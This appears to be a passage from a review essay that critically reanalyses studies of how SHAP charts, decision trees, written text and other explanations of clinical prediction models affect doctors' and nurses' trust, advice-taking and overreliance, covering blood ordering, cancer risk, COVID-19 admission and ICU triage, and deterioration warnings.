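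Unlike the Prescience experiment, this one included advice without an explanation. The system showed its result alone, with SHAP values, or with SHAP values and a written clinical interpretation. Each kind of display had six vignettes, and the researchers varied the order of the displays between participants. This avoids a weakness of the think-aloud study of sepsis treatment, in which everyone saw the SHAP chart after the plain text.

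The main outcome was the weight of advice, which is how far a doctor moves from their first order toward the advised one, as a fraction of the gap between them. A doctor who first orders 2 units of blood, sees advice to order 4, and settles on 3 has a weight of 0.5.

The measure is coarser for blood than for a continuous infusion. A doctor who orders 2 units and sees advice of 3 can't move partway towards it. The measure is also undefined when the first decision already matches the advice, because there is no gap between them.

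The averages for each grade of doctor were:

| Doctors | Result only | Result and SHAP | Result, SHAP and written explanation | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faculty (senior doctors) | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.73 | 0.001 |
| Fellows (in specialist training) | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.135 |
| Residents (in earlier training) | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.004 |

The 63 doctors must have been 11 faculty, nine fellows and 43 residents, because only that split reproduces the overall averages of the usability scores below. Weighting the groups by these sizes gives an overall weight of advice of about 0.50 with the result only, 0.61 with SHAP and 0.73 with the written explanation added, so the SHAP values and the text each raised it by roughly the same amount.

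The explanations made the most difference to the senior doctors. For a first order of 2 units and advice of 4, their averages correspond to final orders of about 2.7 units with the result alone, 3.1 with SHAP and 3.5 with the written explanation. They discounted the result alone more than their juniors did, but with the written explanation all three grades followed the advice to a similar degree. However, the senior group had only eleven people, and their responses varied widely.

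The results also differed by department. In emergency medicine, the weight of advice rose from 0.43 to 0.69 and then to 0.83. Among doctors in surgical departments, it rose only from 0.48 to 0.50 and then to 0.58 (p = 0.67). By the same kind of calculation, there were about 20 of these doctors, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. Still, the clearest gains came from outside the surgical departments, which is a little awkward for a study of blood orders before surgery.

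### What the doctors thought of the displays

The doctors also rated each display on the System Usability Scale, a standard ten-statement questionnaire scored from 0 to 100. The average score was 60.3 for the result only, 68.5 with SHAP and 72.7 with the written explanation (p < 0.001).

The rise in the usability score from 60.3 to 72.7 only partly reflects the explanations making the system easier to operate. Six of the ten statements accounted for about nine-tenths of the rise. The largest change was in agreement with "I think I would like to use this system frequently", which rose from 2.97 to 4.08 out of 5. Agreement that the system was unnecessarily complex hardly changed (1.97, 1.97 and 1.94), and neither did agreement that it was cumbersome. The doctors preferred the fuller displays and did not seem to mind the extra reading, at least in an experiment where no patient was waiting.

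Ratings of trust and of satisfaction with the explanation also rose. Doctors who gave higher ratings for trust, satisfaction and usability tended to follow the advice more, whereas the intensive care experiments had found no such link. If the correlation was calculated across all three displays, differences between the displays may explain part of it, because the fullest display had both the highest ratings and the highest weight of advice.

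The surgical departments were an exception. Their usability scores rose significantly, from 57.9 to 69.1, and so did their trust scores, but their weight of advice did not.

### Acceptance without a measure of correctness

A higher weight of advice improves a doctor's orders only if the advice is right. Suppose a senior doctor starts at 2 units and the system recommends 4. If the patient needs 4, the doctor would end about 1.3 units short with the bare result and 0.5 short with the written explanation. If the patient needs 2, the doctor would order 0.7 units too many with the bare result and 1.5 too many with the explanation. For each format, the weight of advice is the same whether the recommendation is right or wrong.

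The averages combine all the vignettes, so they show that doctors accepted the advice more but not that they made better decisions, whether or not some of the advice was wrong. *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations reveals effects on clinical decision* nevertheless proposes its findings as a guide to best practice. They would be one only if a system's advice were so reliable that a hospital wanted doctors to follow it more closely, and the hospital might then ask whether it needs the doctors' first guess at all.

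Panigutti, Beretta and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the impact of explanations on advice-taking*, measured the same thing for heart attacks and stated that all the advice was right. Their online experiment had 28 usable participants, 20 of them nurses and only five doctors. Each participant assessed two patients, one with each kind of display. They saw the patient's past diagnoses and estimated the chance of a heart attack in the near future from 0 to 100%. They then saw a neural network's prediction and could revise their estimate.

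The explanation came from a method called Doctor XAI rather than SHAP. Blue dots on a timeline marked the past diagnoses that mattered most to the prediction. Yellow dots marked diagnoses that the patient did not have but that would have changed the prediction. A short written summary accompanied the dots.

The median weight of advice was 0 without the explanation and 0.31 with it (p = 0.002). So at least half the participants did not change their estimate when they saw only the prediction. With the explanation, a typical participant who began at 40% would have ended at about 59%.

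The researchers had chosen only patients whom the network correctly expected to have a heart attack, and the network gave a yes or no instead of a probability. The advice therefore always counted as 100%, and any upward revision brought a participant closer to the actual outcome. Participants could not know this, and most real predictions of a heart attack are far from certain, so someone who moved from 40% to 59% may have been behaving sensibly. One doctor complained that the system gave no number although she had been asked for one. The missing number may also explain why the prediction alone had so little influence. In the blood experiment, the result alone already had a weight of about 0.50.

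Panigutti and colleagues used a version of the formula that ignores direction, so it would count a participant who moved away from the advice as having followed it. This is an odd choice for a measure of trust, though it probably matters little when the advice is 100%.

Participants followed the advice more when it was explained, but the explanation had no significant effect on the trust they reported (p = 0.881), the change in their confidence (p = 0.869) or whether they intended to use the system (p = 0.076). Most were dissatisfied with the explanation. A 24-year-old doctor had expected it to make the decision easier but found that the decision became "a lengthy and arduous process". In the blood-ordering experiment, by contrast, the surgical doctors said they trusted explained advice more but did not follow it more.

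Panigutti and colleagues suggest that the result may be a form of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on automated advice, because the explanation influenced people even though they found it unsatisfactory. Participants saw only correct advice, so the study can't distinguish this bias from sensible learning, and Panigutti and colleagues include wrong advice in their plans for future tests. *Fool Me Once?* (2024) ran such a test with medical images, comparing written and visual explanations when both the AI's advice and its explanations could be wrong.

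One nurse described a use that none of these measures would capture. She wrote that doctors in her department were keen to discharge patients, and that an explained prediction could help nurses justify keeping someone in hospital. The explanation could help her argue her case to colleagues whether or not it changed her own estimate.

### What the written explanation added

In the blood experiment, the written explanation was added to the SHAP values, so its advantage could have come from several sources. The text may have contained medical reasoning that the chart lacked, such as why a low blood count matters for a particular operation. It may have repeated the chart's content in words that were easier to follow. Or the longer, more professional-looking display may have been more persuasive regardless of its content. The antidepressant experiment is weak evidence against this last possibility,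 because a single sentence with no useful content did not make psychiatrists follow advice more. However, that sentence was about diagnosis codes and was little like a clinical argument.

Rago, Palfi and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension*, tried to separate the effect of an explanation's content from that of its format. They used QCancer, a formula that estimates a patient's risk of cancer from symptoms and risk factors, and wrote vignettes about patients with possible stomach or gullet cancer. They tested 94 members of the public and 69 medical students. Each participant saw explanations for four patients and rated, from 0 to 10, how well they understood each explanation and how much they trusted it.

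The researchers compared SHAP with Occlusion-1, a simpler attribution method that changes one feature at a time to a healthy reference patient's value and measures how much the prediction falls. In the sepsis example from the first section, where lactate and respiratory rate together raised the risk from 10% to 34%, Occlusion-1 would attribute 34 − 16 = 18 points to lactate and 34 − 20 = 14 to respiratory rate. These add up to 32 points, although the risk rose by only 24, because the method counts the extra effect of the two together twice.

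The excess can be much larger. In one vignette, Joyce, a 65-year-old heavy smoker with indigestion, a poor appetite and difficulty swallowing, has an estimated risk of 31.9%. Occlusion-1 attributes about 31 points to her difficulty swallowing, 29 to her age, 22 to the indigestion, 18 to the smoking and 11 to the loss of appetite, and subtracts 2 for her weight, for a total of 108 points. Each number is still easy to put into words. The 31 points for swallowing mean that if Joyce could swallow normally and nothing else changed, her estimated risk would be about 1%.

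SHAP values have no such simple interpretation, so the researchers did not write a text version of them. Half the participants compared a SHAP chart with an Occlusion-1 chart, and the other half compared a SHAP chart with Occlusion-1 in text. The text listed statements such as "heavy smoking increased this risk by 17.675%".

Both groups said they understood the Occlusion-1 text better than the SHAP chart, by 0.80 points among the public and 0.67 among the students. Neither group reported understanding the Occlusion-1 chart significantly better than the SHAP chart. Rago and colleagues conclude that the text, rather than the method, may explain the preference for Occlusion-1.

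This conclusion is better supported for the public than for the students. The cleanest test of format compares the Occlusion-1 text with the Occlusion-1 chart, which contain the same numbers. The public rated the text 1.06 points easier to understand (p = 0.030), but the students rated the two almost equally (the chart scored 0.09 higher, p = 0.841). Trust in the text and the chart did not differ significantly in either group. The students trusted the Occlusion-1 chart more than the SHAP chart (p = 0.035), but both were charts, so this difference comes from their content. Medical students have more practice with graphs than most people, and the doctors in the blood experiment are probably more like the students than the public.

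The ratings also overstate how much people understood. Rago and colleagues asked participants to choose the correct description of what the percentages meant from four options, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time. Converted from the published odds, the success rates among the public were about 32% for SHAP and 24% for Occlusion-1. Among the students, they were about 24% for SHAP and 39% for Occlusion-1. Only the students' rate for Occlusion-1 was reliably better than guessing. Most participants could name the most important factor, and the average ratings of understanding were between 5 and 7 out of 10, but most participants could not tell what the numbers measured. Some of the wording was subtle, so the test may have been too hard. Still, a clinician who thinks a SHAP percentage is a share of the patient's risk would have chosen one of the wrong answers.

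Unlike the work above, two earlier QCancer experiments, both summarised by Rago and colleagues, asked general practitioners to make decisions. In the first, seeing the algorithm's estimate made doctors more or less inclined to refer the patient in 26% of cases, but reversed their decision in only 3%. The changed decisions agreed better with clinical guidelines. In the second, Pálfi and colleagues added a chart of how much each factor contributed to the prediction, but it increased neither trust in the algorithm nor use of it. They suspected that the doctors found the chart hard to understand.

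A written explanation might have worked better for those doctors, as it did in the blood experiment. To learn why, researchers could give some doctors a text that only restates the SHAP values and others a text that adds medical reasons. If both texts had the same effect, plain wording would be enough. If only the text with medical reasons influenced the doctors, researchers would next need to check where those reasons came from, because a sound argument for ordering 4 units of blood may be unrelated to how the model arrived at 4.

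## Admission and triage decisions for patients with COVID-19

During the COVID-19 pandemic, emergency doctors had to decide which infected patients needed a hospital bed, and intensive care doctors risked having to turn people away. Doctors have less time to study an explanation when making these decisions than when planning a blood order. Researchers in Manchester, Vienna and Pavia each showed clinicians predictions with explanations for such decisions.

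### A score for cancer patients

CORONET (COVID-19 Risk in Oncology Evaluation Tool) advises whether to admit a cancer patient who has COVID-19. Its model averages the output of many decision trees to give a score from 0 to 3. The developers coded past patients as 0 if they went home, 1 if they stayed in hospital, 2 if they also needed oxygen and 3 if they died. The tool recommends discharge for scores below 1.0 and admission for scores above it. A score over 2.3 indicates a high risk of severe illness.

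Two charts explain the score. One shows SHAP values as bars pointing towards discharge or admission. The other plots every patient in the training data by score and actual outcome, and a star marks the current patient. Some patients who died had scores below the admission threshold, so a careful viewer could see that the tool makes dangerous mistakes.

Wysocki, Davies and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals*, tested CORONET with 18 doctors, four nurses and a pharmacist, who all worked with cancer patients who had COVID-19. In an online questionnaire, the participants decided whether to admit or discharge ten invented patients. For the first five, they saw only the recommendation and the score on a coloured bar. For the other five, they also saw both charts. Everyone saw the patients in the same order, and always with a recommendation.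 Two experienced oncologists had determined the correct decision for each patient.

### Two patients who should have stayed in hospital

The researchers designed two cases in which CORONET would wrongly recommend discharge. The tool assesses only how severe the COVID-19 is likely to become, and both patients needed admission for another reason. Daniel, in the first set, had started chemotherapy for lymphoma three days earlier and had tumour lysis syndrome, in which dying cancer cells release their contents faster than the kidneys can clear them. Christine, in the second set, needed admission because of her recent chemotherapy.

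Fifteen of the 23 participants (65%) sent Daniel home, and 11 (48%) sent Christine home. When the tool was right, participants' decisions matched the oncologists' almost 90% of the time. Wysocki and colleagues argue that all ten cases were about equally difficult and conclude that staff relied too heavily on the tool.

This is plausible, but without a no-advice condition we can't tell how many participants would have discharged Daniel anyway. Some may have missed the cancer emergency unaided, because the questionnaire was about COVID-19 and the group included general practitioners and a pharmacist.

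Four fewer people followed the wrong advice when it came with an explanation, which is only weak evidence that the explanation helped. Even if all four had followed the unexplained advice for Daniel and rejected the explained advice for Christine, and nobody had done the reverse, an exact test would give p = 0.125. The emergency may also have been easier to recognise in Christine's case.

The SHAP chart could not have revealed the problem directly, because it ranks only the inputs the model uses. Tumour lysis syndrome was not an input, so it had no bar, just as asthma had none in the warnings about low blood oxygen. At best, a participant might have noticed that nothing on the chart concerned the chemotherapy. One participant later suggested that the tool should take active chemotherapy into account, because patients receiving it may still need intravenous antibiotics and monitoring. But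 when Wysocki and colleagues asked participants whether they understood when and why CORONET might be wrong, 13 gave the same rating with the explanation as without it, and four gave a lower one. A plain note that the score does not account for cancer emergencies might have helped more than either chart.

### Faster agreement and slower disagreement

The researchers also timed each decision. The median times were:

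| Display | Decision matched the advice | Decision went against the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Score only | 48 seconds | 61 seconds |
| Score and explanation | 38 seconds | 84 seconds |

Wysocki and colleagues found that people who agreed with the tool decided faster when they had an explanation. The researchers take this as a sign of confirmation bias, the tendency to accept whatever supports an existing view. People who disagreed with the tool took longer when they had an explanation, which the researchers take as a sign that it made them reflect and so rely less on the tool.

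Neither conclusion is secure. Participants made only one decision per patient, after seeing the advice, so the experiment did not record their initial judgments. A participant who abandoned a correct first impression to follow the tool was counted as agreeing with it. The explained cases also came second, when participants already knew the format, and this alone could explain the drop from 48 to 38 seconds (p = 0.042). The rise from 61 to 84 seconds was not significant (p = 0.17). With the explanation, disagreeing took significantly longer than agreeing, but people tend to deliberate longer and disagree more on hard cases, whether or not they see an explanation.

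Wysocki and colleagues suggest that extra mental effort may explain why some participants reacted badly to the explanations. They did not measure effort separately, and 18 of the 23 participants said the SHAP chart was easy to interpret. The total time participants spent on each of the two sets of patients did not differ significantly. Nine participants spent less than six minutes in total on the ten patients, so some of them can't have studied the charts very closely.

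### What the staff said about CORONET

Participants answered the same seven questions about CORONET after each set of patients, and none of the answers changed significantly. Six people said the tool was more helpful for making safe decisions with an explanation, and six said it was less helpful. When the tool agreed with them, five felt more reassured with the explanation than without it, and eight felt less reassured. The answers about reassurance fit poorly with the idea that explanations encouraged people to accept what they already believed.

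The largest change was in clinicians' ratings of whether the tool helped when they were unsure what to do. Twelve ratings rose and five fell (p = 0.056). The paper's conclusion calls this "strong evidence" that explanations help with ambiguous cases, but the result narrowly missed statistical significance, came from one question out of seven, and reflects only clinicians' opinions. The claim that explanations teach less experienced staff has even weaker support. Three of the twelve clinicians whose ratings rose had rated their own knowledge of these patients as low, but nobody tested whether they had learned anything.

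In the questionnaire's opening section, 20 of the 23 participants said it was important to know which features contributed to a recommendation, and 22 said the same of the model's uncertainty. The difference was not significant. CORONET showed the contributing features but not the model's uncertainty. Many participants seem to have treated the score as one consideration among several. One wrote, "If my gut said admit, irrespective of any score, I would admit."

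### Rating survival for scarce intensive care beds

Triage usually means putting the most urgent patients first. In a severe shortage, it can also mean deciding who receives intensive care and who receives only palliative care. Laxar, Eitenberger and colleagues (2023), in *The influence of explainable vs non-explainable clinical decision support systems*, simulated this kind of triage with 32 anaesthetists and intensive care doctors at the Medical University of Vienna. Of the 32, 21 were still in training.

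Each doctor received four binders with the records of 59 real, critically ill ward patients and had four hours to assess them. For each patient, they estimated the chance of survival with intensive care, saw a computer's estimate and gave a second estimate. They then chose between intensive care and palliative care. The shortage of beds was due to the pandemic, but the paper does not describe the patients as having COVID-19.

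The doctors believed that two independent AI systems were advising them, one of which explained its estimates, but both displays showed the same number for a given patient, from a formula adapted from a COVID-19 mortality score. The explanation was a SHAP-style chart that ranked influential factors by importance. The researchers had made up some of the factors and generated all the values at random.

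The experiment therefore tested whether something that looks like an explanation makes advice more persuasive, much as the placebo did in the antidepressant experiment.

The chart did not increase the weight of advice, which had a median of 0.31 with the chart and 0.35 without it (p = 0.115). This is better evidence than most null results in the field, because it comes from more than 1,800 pairs of estimates and the researchers had planned for enough participants to detect a difference of 0.2. In the blood-ordering and heart attack experiments, by contrast, explanations raised the weight of advice considerably. The random values may explain the difference, as doctors questioned some of the factors afterwards, and Laxar and colleagues suggest that this made them sceptical of the advice. If so, they were right to be suspicious of the chart, but the estimate beside it was the same with or without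 the chart.

The doctors left their estimate unchanged in 30% of cases. In the rest, they typically moved halfway to the computer's figure. The median change across all cases was only 4 percentage points, but that could matter for a borderline patient. According to the study's statistical model, a patient with an estimated survival of 50.6% had a 50% chance of being admitted to intensive care, and one at 70.8% had a 95% chance. Raising the first patient's estimate by 4 points would increase the chance of admission to about 64%. The doctors chose between intensive and palliative care only after seeing the advice, so we don't know how many choices it reversed. The experiment also did not assess whether the doctors' second estimates were more accurate than their first.

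### Trust in the random chart

At the end of the session, the doctors rated their trust in the software at a median of 4 out of 10, and 30 of the 32 reported fairly strong distrust in some cases. In February 2023, seven to fourteen months later, Laxar and colleagues asked them to recall how much they had trusted each system. Those who remembered gave a median of 7 to the system that gave explanations and 4 to the other (p = 0.007).

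The Vienna doctors therefore remembered trusting a system more when it gave a meaningless explanation, although they had not followed its advice more. They may have forgotten the details and assumed that they had placed more trust in the system that gave reasons. In the intensive care experiments, too, doctors' ratings of explanations did not match their behaviour. But the Vienna doctors judged the software's overall influence on them well. Their ratings of its influence correlated strongly with their weight of advice (0.81), perhaps because they had written down a figure before and after the advice 59 times.

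They also rated the AI as a greater influence on their estimates (5.7 out of 10) than calculated medical scores (3.8), without knowing that the AI was itself a calculated score. They rated patients' age (8.9) and living situation (7.2) highest. In the questionnaire before the experiment, several had said that triage depends on experience as well as checklists, and one described some aspects as not "necessarily quantifiable".

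### How much time pressure there was

Laxar and colleagues suggest that the time limit left doctors little opportunity to question the advice. But every doctor had the same limit, so the experiment can't show what difference it made. The limit also may not have been very tight. Doctors had four hours for 59 patients, or about four minutes each, and the median doctor finished an hour early, after about three minutes per patient. The CORONET participants had no time limit and typically spent less than a minute and a half on each case, although they had much less to read.

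The researchers had expected doctors to rely more on the computer as they tired during the session. The doctors sped up, from a median of 198 seconds on the first patient to 152 on the last, but their weight of advice did not change significantly, nor did it vary with the time of day. Three hours of repetitive work is less tiring than a night shift in an overcrowded hospital, and three quarters of the doctors already had experience of triage.

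There are arguments for and against giving explanations to people who must decide quickly. *To explain or not to explain?* considers a system that helps emergency dispatchers recognise cardiac arrests. It argues that a dispatcher who disagrees with an unexplained warning has no time to investigate and can only obey or ignore it, so the system does not really support a decision. In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, an interview study, seven clinicians thought explanations could relieve mental overload and prompt safety checks. But catching an error requires comparing the explanation with the patient's record, and a doctor in a hurry has less time to do that. Laxar and colleagues favour systems in which the doctor and the computer challenge each other's reasoning, but they accept that this would take longer. An experiment could settle some of this by giving doctors the same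 cases with and without a tight time limit, using real explanations and including some wrong advice.

### Three ways to explain a prediction

Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues (2025), in *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, asked clinicians for their opinions on explanations rather than for decisions. Two models predicted whether COVID-19 patients in the emergency department of the San Matteo hospital in Pavia needed admission or could go home. The inputs included age, breathing problems, blood tests, other illnesses and chest X-ray features that software had converted into numbers.

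Five emergency doctors and five infectious-disease doctors from the hospital each reviewed ten real patients. For every patient, they saw three explanations in random order:

- a SHAP chart for a "black box" model
- a small decision tree for the same model, from a method called AraucanaXAI
- a diagram of a Bayesian network, a separate model that links the inputs and the outcome through probabilities

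AraucanaXAI generates artificial patients who resemble the real one, then trains a decision tree to imitate the model on this group. The explanation is the patient's path through the tree, expressed as a series of if-then rules. The tree made the same prediction as the model for 48 of the 50 patients. For the other two, doctors saw rules that led to a different prediction from the model's.

The doctors rated each explanation from 1 to 6 on how intuitively understandable it was and how much it helped them make a proper decision (which Bergomi and colleagues call actionability). Orłowska's master's thesis on the same experiment, *A mixed-methods investigation of clinician attitudes towards explainable AI*, reports that SHAP scored highest on both and the Bayesian network lowest, and that all the differences were significant. Doctors who found an explanation easier to understand also tended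 to find it more helpful. This link was weak and not significant for emergency doctors rating the trees, so understanding a set of rules did not necessarily make it useful to them.

Two of the doctors, who thought aloud as they worked, spent an average of 17 seconds on each SHAP chart and more than 30 seconds on each tree. At that rate, the Vienna doctors could have read a SHAP chart in about a tenth of the time they spent on each patient, although checking it against the records would have taken longer.

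Their comments show how small details can make a display harder to use. One tree tested whether "difficulty breathing" was less than 0.5, which confused the infectious-disease doctor because the display also gave difficulty breathing as "false". The model probably stores no as 0 and yes as 1, so the two would mean the same thing. The emergency doctor liked SHAP but complained that one chart "drags everything to one side in a way too striking". That doctor disagreed with the prediction, and the chart was easy to understand but didn't help.

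### Agreement with wrong predictions

Bergomi and colleagues chose patients so that half of the predictions were wrong. The doctors still agreed with 86% of all the predictions, which the researchers see as a sign of overreliance. According to the thesis, doctors rejected 11 of the 50 wrong predictions and three of the 50 right ones. They were somewhat better than chance at spotting errors but accepted 78% of the wrong predictions. Following eight of the 11 wrong predictions they rejected would have meant sending home a patient whom the hospital had admitted, which is usually the more dangerous mistake.

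The 78% figure probably overstates the overreliance. A prediction counted as wrong if it differed from what the hospital had done during the pandemic, and another competent doctor might have decided differently. The think-aloud sessions also suggested that many wrong predictions were about borderline patients. Doctors saw the five correct predictions first, which may have built their trust before the errors began.

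The experiment can't show whether explanations caused any of this agreement, because the doctors gave no decision of their own before seeing the prediction and every patient's prediction came with explanations. The doctors answered a single question about agreement after viewing all three explanations, so the experiment also can't show whether SHAP, their favourite, made them more or less likely to accept a mistaken prediction than the trees did.

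### Emergency and infectious-disease doctors

For each patient, the doctors also named the explanation they found most suitable. Infectious-disease doctors chose SHAP 72% of the time, while emergency doctors chose it 44% of the time and the decision tree 36%. Bergomi and colleagues describe these as percentages of clinicians, but with only five doctors in each specialty, they must be percentages of the 50 choices each group made. One doctor with a strong preference could shift a group's figure by up to 20 percentage points.

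Emergency and infectious-disease doctors differed significantly in how they rated the Bayesian network, but not in how understandable or helpful they found SHAP or the trees. Emergency doctors found all three explanations about equally helpful, whereas infectious-disease doctors clearly preferred SHAP. The researchers also paired doctors with similar experience, one from each specialty, and the two doctors in a pair agreed poorly when rating the same explanations of the same patients. The researchers formed no pairs within a specialty, so some of the apparent difference between specialties may be ordinary variation between individuals.

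Bergomi and colleagues suggest that decision trees suit emergency doctors because they resemble the flowcharts these doctors use to make rapid decisions. They report that the emergency doctor who thought aloud appreciated the resemblance. The idea is reasonable, but the same doctor said SHAP had won "by a wide margin" in one case. The infectious-disease doctor also thought that emergency doctors reason in algorithms, whereas on the ward she decides by seeing the patient. When shown the record of a 92-year-old man with pneumonia, she objected that she needed to examine him, and none of the three explanations could replace an examination.

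## Nurses and physicians reading explanations of deterioration warnings

Most of the participants in the experiments so far were doctors. On an ordinary ward, a nurse is often the first to see a warning that a patient is getting worse, and has to decide whether to check the patient again, call a doctor or carry on. Brown and colleagues, whose ranking task appeared in the first section, studied both professions. Their 39 participants, who worked in critical care and hospital medicine at two American health systems, were 21 nurses, 17 physicians (11 still in training) and one person who did not state a role. The online questionnaire took 48 minutes on average, and 23 of the 62 people who started it did not finish. Those who finished were probably more interested in explanations than their colleagues.

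### Three explanations of the same patient

The model estimated the risk that a ward patient would die or move to intensive care within 24 hours. It resembled eCART, an early warning score in clinical use, but used a neural network designed for measurements that change over time. The researchers trained it on 284,302 hospital admissions, using 55 variables from the record, including vital signs and laboratory results.

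For the test, the researchers randomly chose five patients with very high predicted risk, then altered some of their measurements to raise the risk further. One of the researchers, a physician, checked that the altered cases were realistic and looked high-risk. For each patient, participants saw an attribution, a counterfactual and a rule, one at a time and in random order.

The attribution display had a small graph for each of five to seven inputs, with red bars marking how much each measurement had contributed at each moment. The contributions came from Integrated Gradients. SHAP compares predictions with an input known and unknown, whereas Integrated Gradients moves gradually from a reference patient to the real one and adds up how steeply the prediction responds to each input along the way. If *f* is the model, *x* the patient and *x*′ the reference patient, the contribution of input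 *i* is

$$(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\bigl(x'+\alpha(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

SHAP and Integrated Gradients often give similar answers. Suppose the sepsis model from the first section calculates the percentage risk as 10 + 10*L* + 6*R* + 8*LR*, where lactate (*L*) and respiratory rate (*R*) both run from 0 for the reference patient to 1 for this one. Integrated Gradients gives 14 points to lactate and 10 to respiratory rate, as SHAP does. If the last term were 8*L*²*R*, the four predictions in the original example would stay the same, and so would the SHAP values. Integrated Gradients would give lactate 15.3 points and respiratory rate 8.7, because its values also depend on how the risk rises between 0 and 1.

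Integrated Gradients requires a model whose output changes smoothly. The current version of eCART is a gradient boosted model, which developers normally build from decision trees, and a tree's output jumps in steps. A hospital that wanted to explain the deployed score would probably have to use SHAP or a similar method, so even a clear result for Integrated Gradients might not apply to that score.

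The researchers also rescaled the contributions. In their example, a bar of 4.5 for the patient's oxygen supply means that this measurement raised the predicted risk by 4.5 standard deviations more than the average measurement did. A nurse can see which measurement stands out but not how many percentage points of risk it added, so even the tallest bar may represent a tiny contribution.

The counterfactual showed a set of changes that would take the same patient out of the highest-risk group: a lower heart rate, respiratory rate and oxygen supply, and a higher blood pressure. These changes are not treatment advice, because a nurse who turned down the oxygen would lower the model's estimate but might harm the patient. A patient with the changed values would not necessarily be safe either, since a risk just below the 95th percentile is enough to leave the group.

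The rule took the form "if these conditions hold, then the patient is high-risk". In the example, the conditions were a lactate above 1.4 and, five hours later, a respiratory rate above 20, a heart rate above 92 and any supplemental oxygen. As long as these conditions held, changes to other measurements were unlikely to alter the warning. The thresholds are mild, and many laboratories would report a lactate of 1.5 as normal. A clinician might reasonably wonder why such a patient was among the sickest on the ward.

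### The preference for attributions

Participants rated their agreement with statements about each explanation from −2 (disagree strongly) to +2 (agree strongly). The averages across the five patients, with two other results, were:

| | Attribution | Counterfactual | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| It increased my trust in the prediction | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| It increased my understanding of the model | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
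| I understood the explanation | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Changes to the ranking of danger signs | 0.81 | 0.54 | 0.68 |
| Positive written comments | 15 of 24 | 4 of 23 | 5 of 25 |

The attribution did best on every measure, and its lead in the first four rows was statistically significant after adjustment for explanation order, patient and participant background. But the rating differences are small. An average of 0.54 is about halfway between "I'm neutral about it" and "I agree somewhat". When participants gave each type an overall rating at the end, the attribution's lead in trust was no longer significant (p = 0.059).

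People asked whether an explanation increased their trust have to judge what caused their trust to change. A comparison with participants who saw only the warning would be more convincing, but everyone in the experiment saw all three explanations.

The changes to participants' lists of five danger signs are closer to a measure of behaviour, but the attribution had an advantage here that had little to do with its method. It gave participants more material for revising their lists, because it always showed at least five inputs, each with a measure of importance, while the counterfactual and the rule each averaged 3.8 inputs. The researchers also added any input that appeared in the other two explanations to the attribution display.

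Participants probably left the list unchanged after most viewings. The average of 0.81 had a standard deviation of 1.44. If both figures describe individual viewings, and a revision could change at most five positions, then at least 57% of viewings led to no change. The questionnaire filled in participants' previous answers, which made it easy to keep them.

The patient table also limited what physicians could list, because it showed only 13 of the model's 55 inputs, all taken from the study's explanations. Physicians therefore could not point to a worrying measurement that every explanation had left out, which is one of the best uses of an explanation.

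The experiment had no expert ranking to compare the revised lists with, so it can't show whether they were better. Brown and colleagues may be right that explanations "can improve clinicians' decision-making" by highlighting important features, but the experiment did not test this, because their participants made no decisions about care.

Of the 39 participants, 30 (77%) wanted an attribution to show only the few most important features. Eighteen (46%) wanted several types of explanation together, and seven of those wanted all three. According to the paper's introduction, clinicians "generally prefer" to see multiple types together, but slightly more than half of the participants did not ask for this. Counterfactuals attracted 15 negative comments out of 23, yet 15 of the 18 participants who wanted a combination included them. Participants may have disliked counterfactuals on their own but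 found them useful as a supplement.

### How physicians and nurses valued explanations

Participants rated how important it was for a clinical model to come with explanations, both before and after seeing the five patients. Nurses' average rating was 1.0 both times, while physicians' rose from 1.50 to 1.89 out of a maximum of 2 (p = 0.017).

If the physician group included the participant with no stated role, its published averages and standard deviations fit only one set of answers, in which 10 of the 18 chose the strongest answer before the exercise and 16 did afterward. The shift is real, but it depends on a few people, and these physicians already thought explanations were important.

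The evidence that the two professions responded differently is weaker. The published tests analyze each profession separately and do not compare the two changes. Across all participants, the rise was not significant (p = 0.127). Nurses also made up 16 of the 23 participants from Wisconsin but only 5 of the 16 from Chicago, so a difference between the hospitals could look like a difference between the professions.

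Nurses and physicians did not differ significantly in how much they said the explanations increased their trust, or in how often they revised their lists. These measures therefore provide no evidence that the explanations were less useful to nurses.

Brown and colleagues suggest that physicians value explanations because they have to work out a diagnosis and a treatment, while nurses more often follow protocols that an explanation would not change. A protocol might require a nurse to repeat the vital signs and call the doctor at a certain score, whatever produced the score. Similarly, in *A qualitative research framework for the design of user-centered displays of explanations*, physicians wanted insight into the patient's condition and nurses wanted information they could act on. Jung and colleagues (2026) also found that physicians and intensive care nurses needed different information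 from an explanation display, and suggest that nurses prefer concise points they can use, while physicians benefit from more detail.

These differences are in what clinicians said they needed. A nurse deciding whether to wake a doctor at night might find an explanation more useful than the doctor would. In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, a junior doctor said such tools can become "bargaining chips" between clinical team members, because people trust written data over someone's gut feeling. That could help a nurse who is right to be worried, but make it harder for that nurse to be heard if the score is low.

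### Five high-risk patients and no false alarms

A hospital cannot judge from the favourable ratings whether explanations lead to overreliance, because all five warnings were right. The researchers also told participants at the start of each case that the model had flagged the patient, then asked which measurements showed the danger, without giving them the option of answering that the patient looked fine.

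One nurse in the study might trust every warning more when it comes with an explanation, while another might check the explanation against the chart and trust the warning more only when the two agree. If all five warnings they saw were genuine, both nurses would report the same increase in trust. They would behave differently only when a warning was false, as most were at Stanford's threshold for the Epic Deterioration Index. If a display made staff take every warning more seriously, they would go to many patients who did not need them.

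More trust might still help if nurses currently ignore too many genuine warnings. To find out, researchers would need to measure what participants do, such as calling a rapid response team, and include patients whom the model had flagged for poor reasons. Bergomi and colleagues did include wrong predictions in their study of COVID-19 admissions, and doctors accepted 78% of them when shown explanations. SHAP was the doctors' favourite in that study too, so the popularity of attributions is weak evidence that they help people catch errors.

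Brown and colleagues warn that earlier experiments found worse decisions when explanations accompanied wrong predictions, but they still recommend that developers prioritize attributions. Their recommendation is a reasonable guide to which of the three formats clinicians like best, but a much less reliable guide to patient safety.

### Showing a patient's trend

Doctors and nurses rarely judge a patient from one set of measurements. A respiratory rate of 24 is more worrying if it was 16 an hour ago than if it was 30. The usual SHAP chart has one bar per input and does not show this history well.

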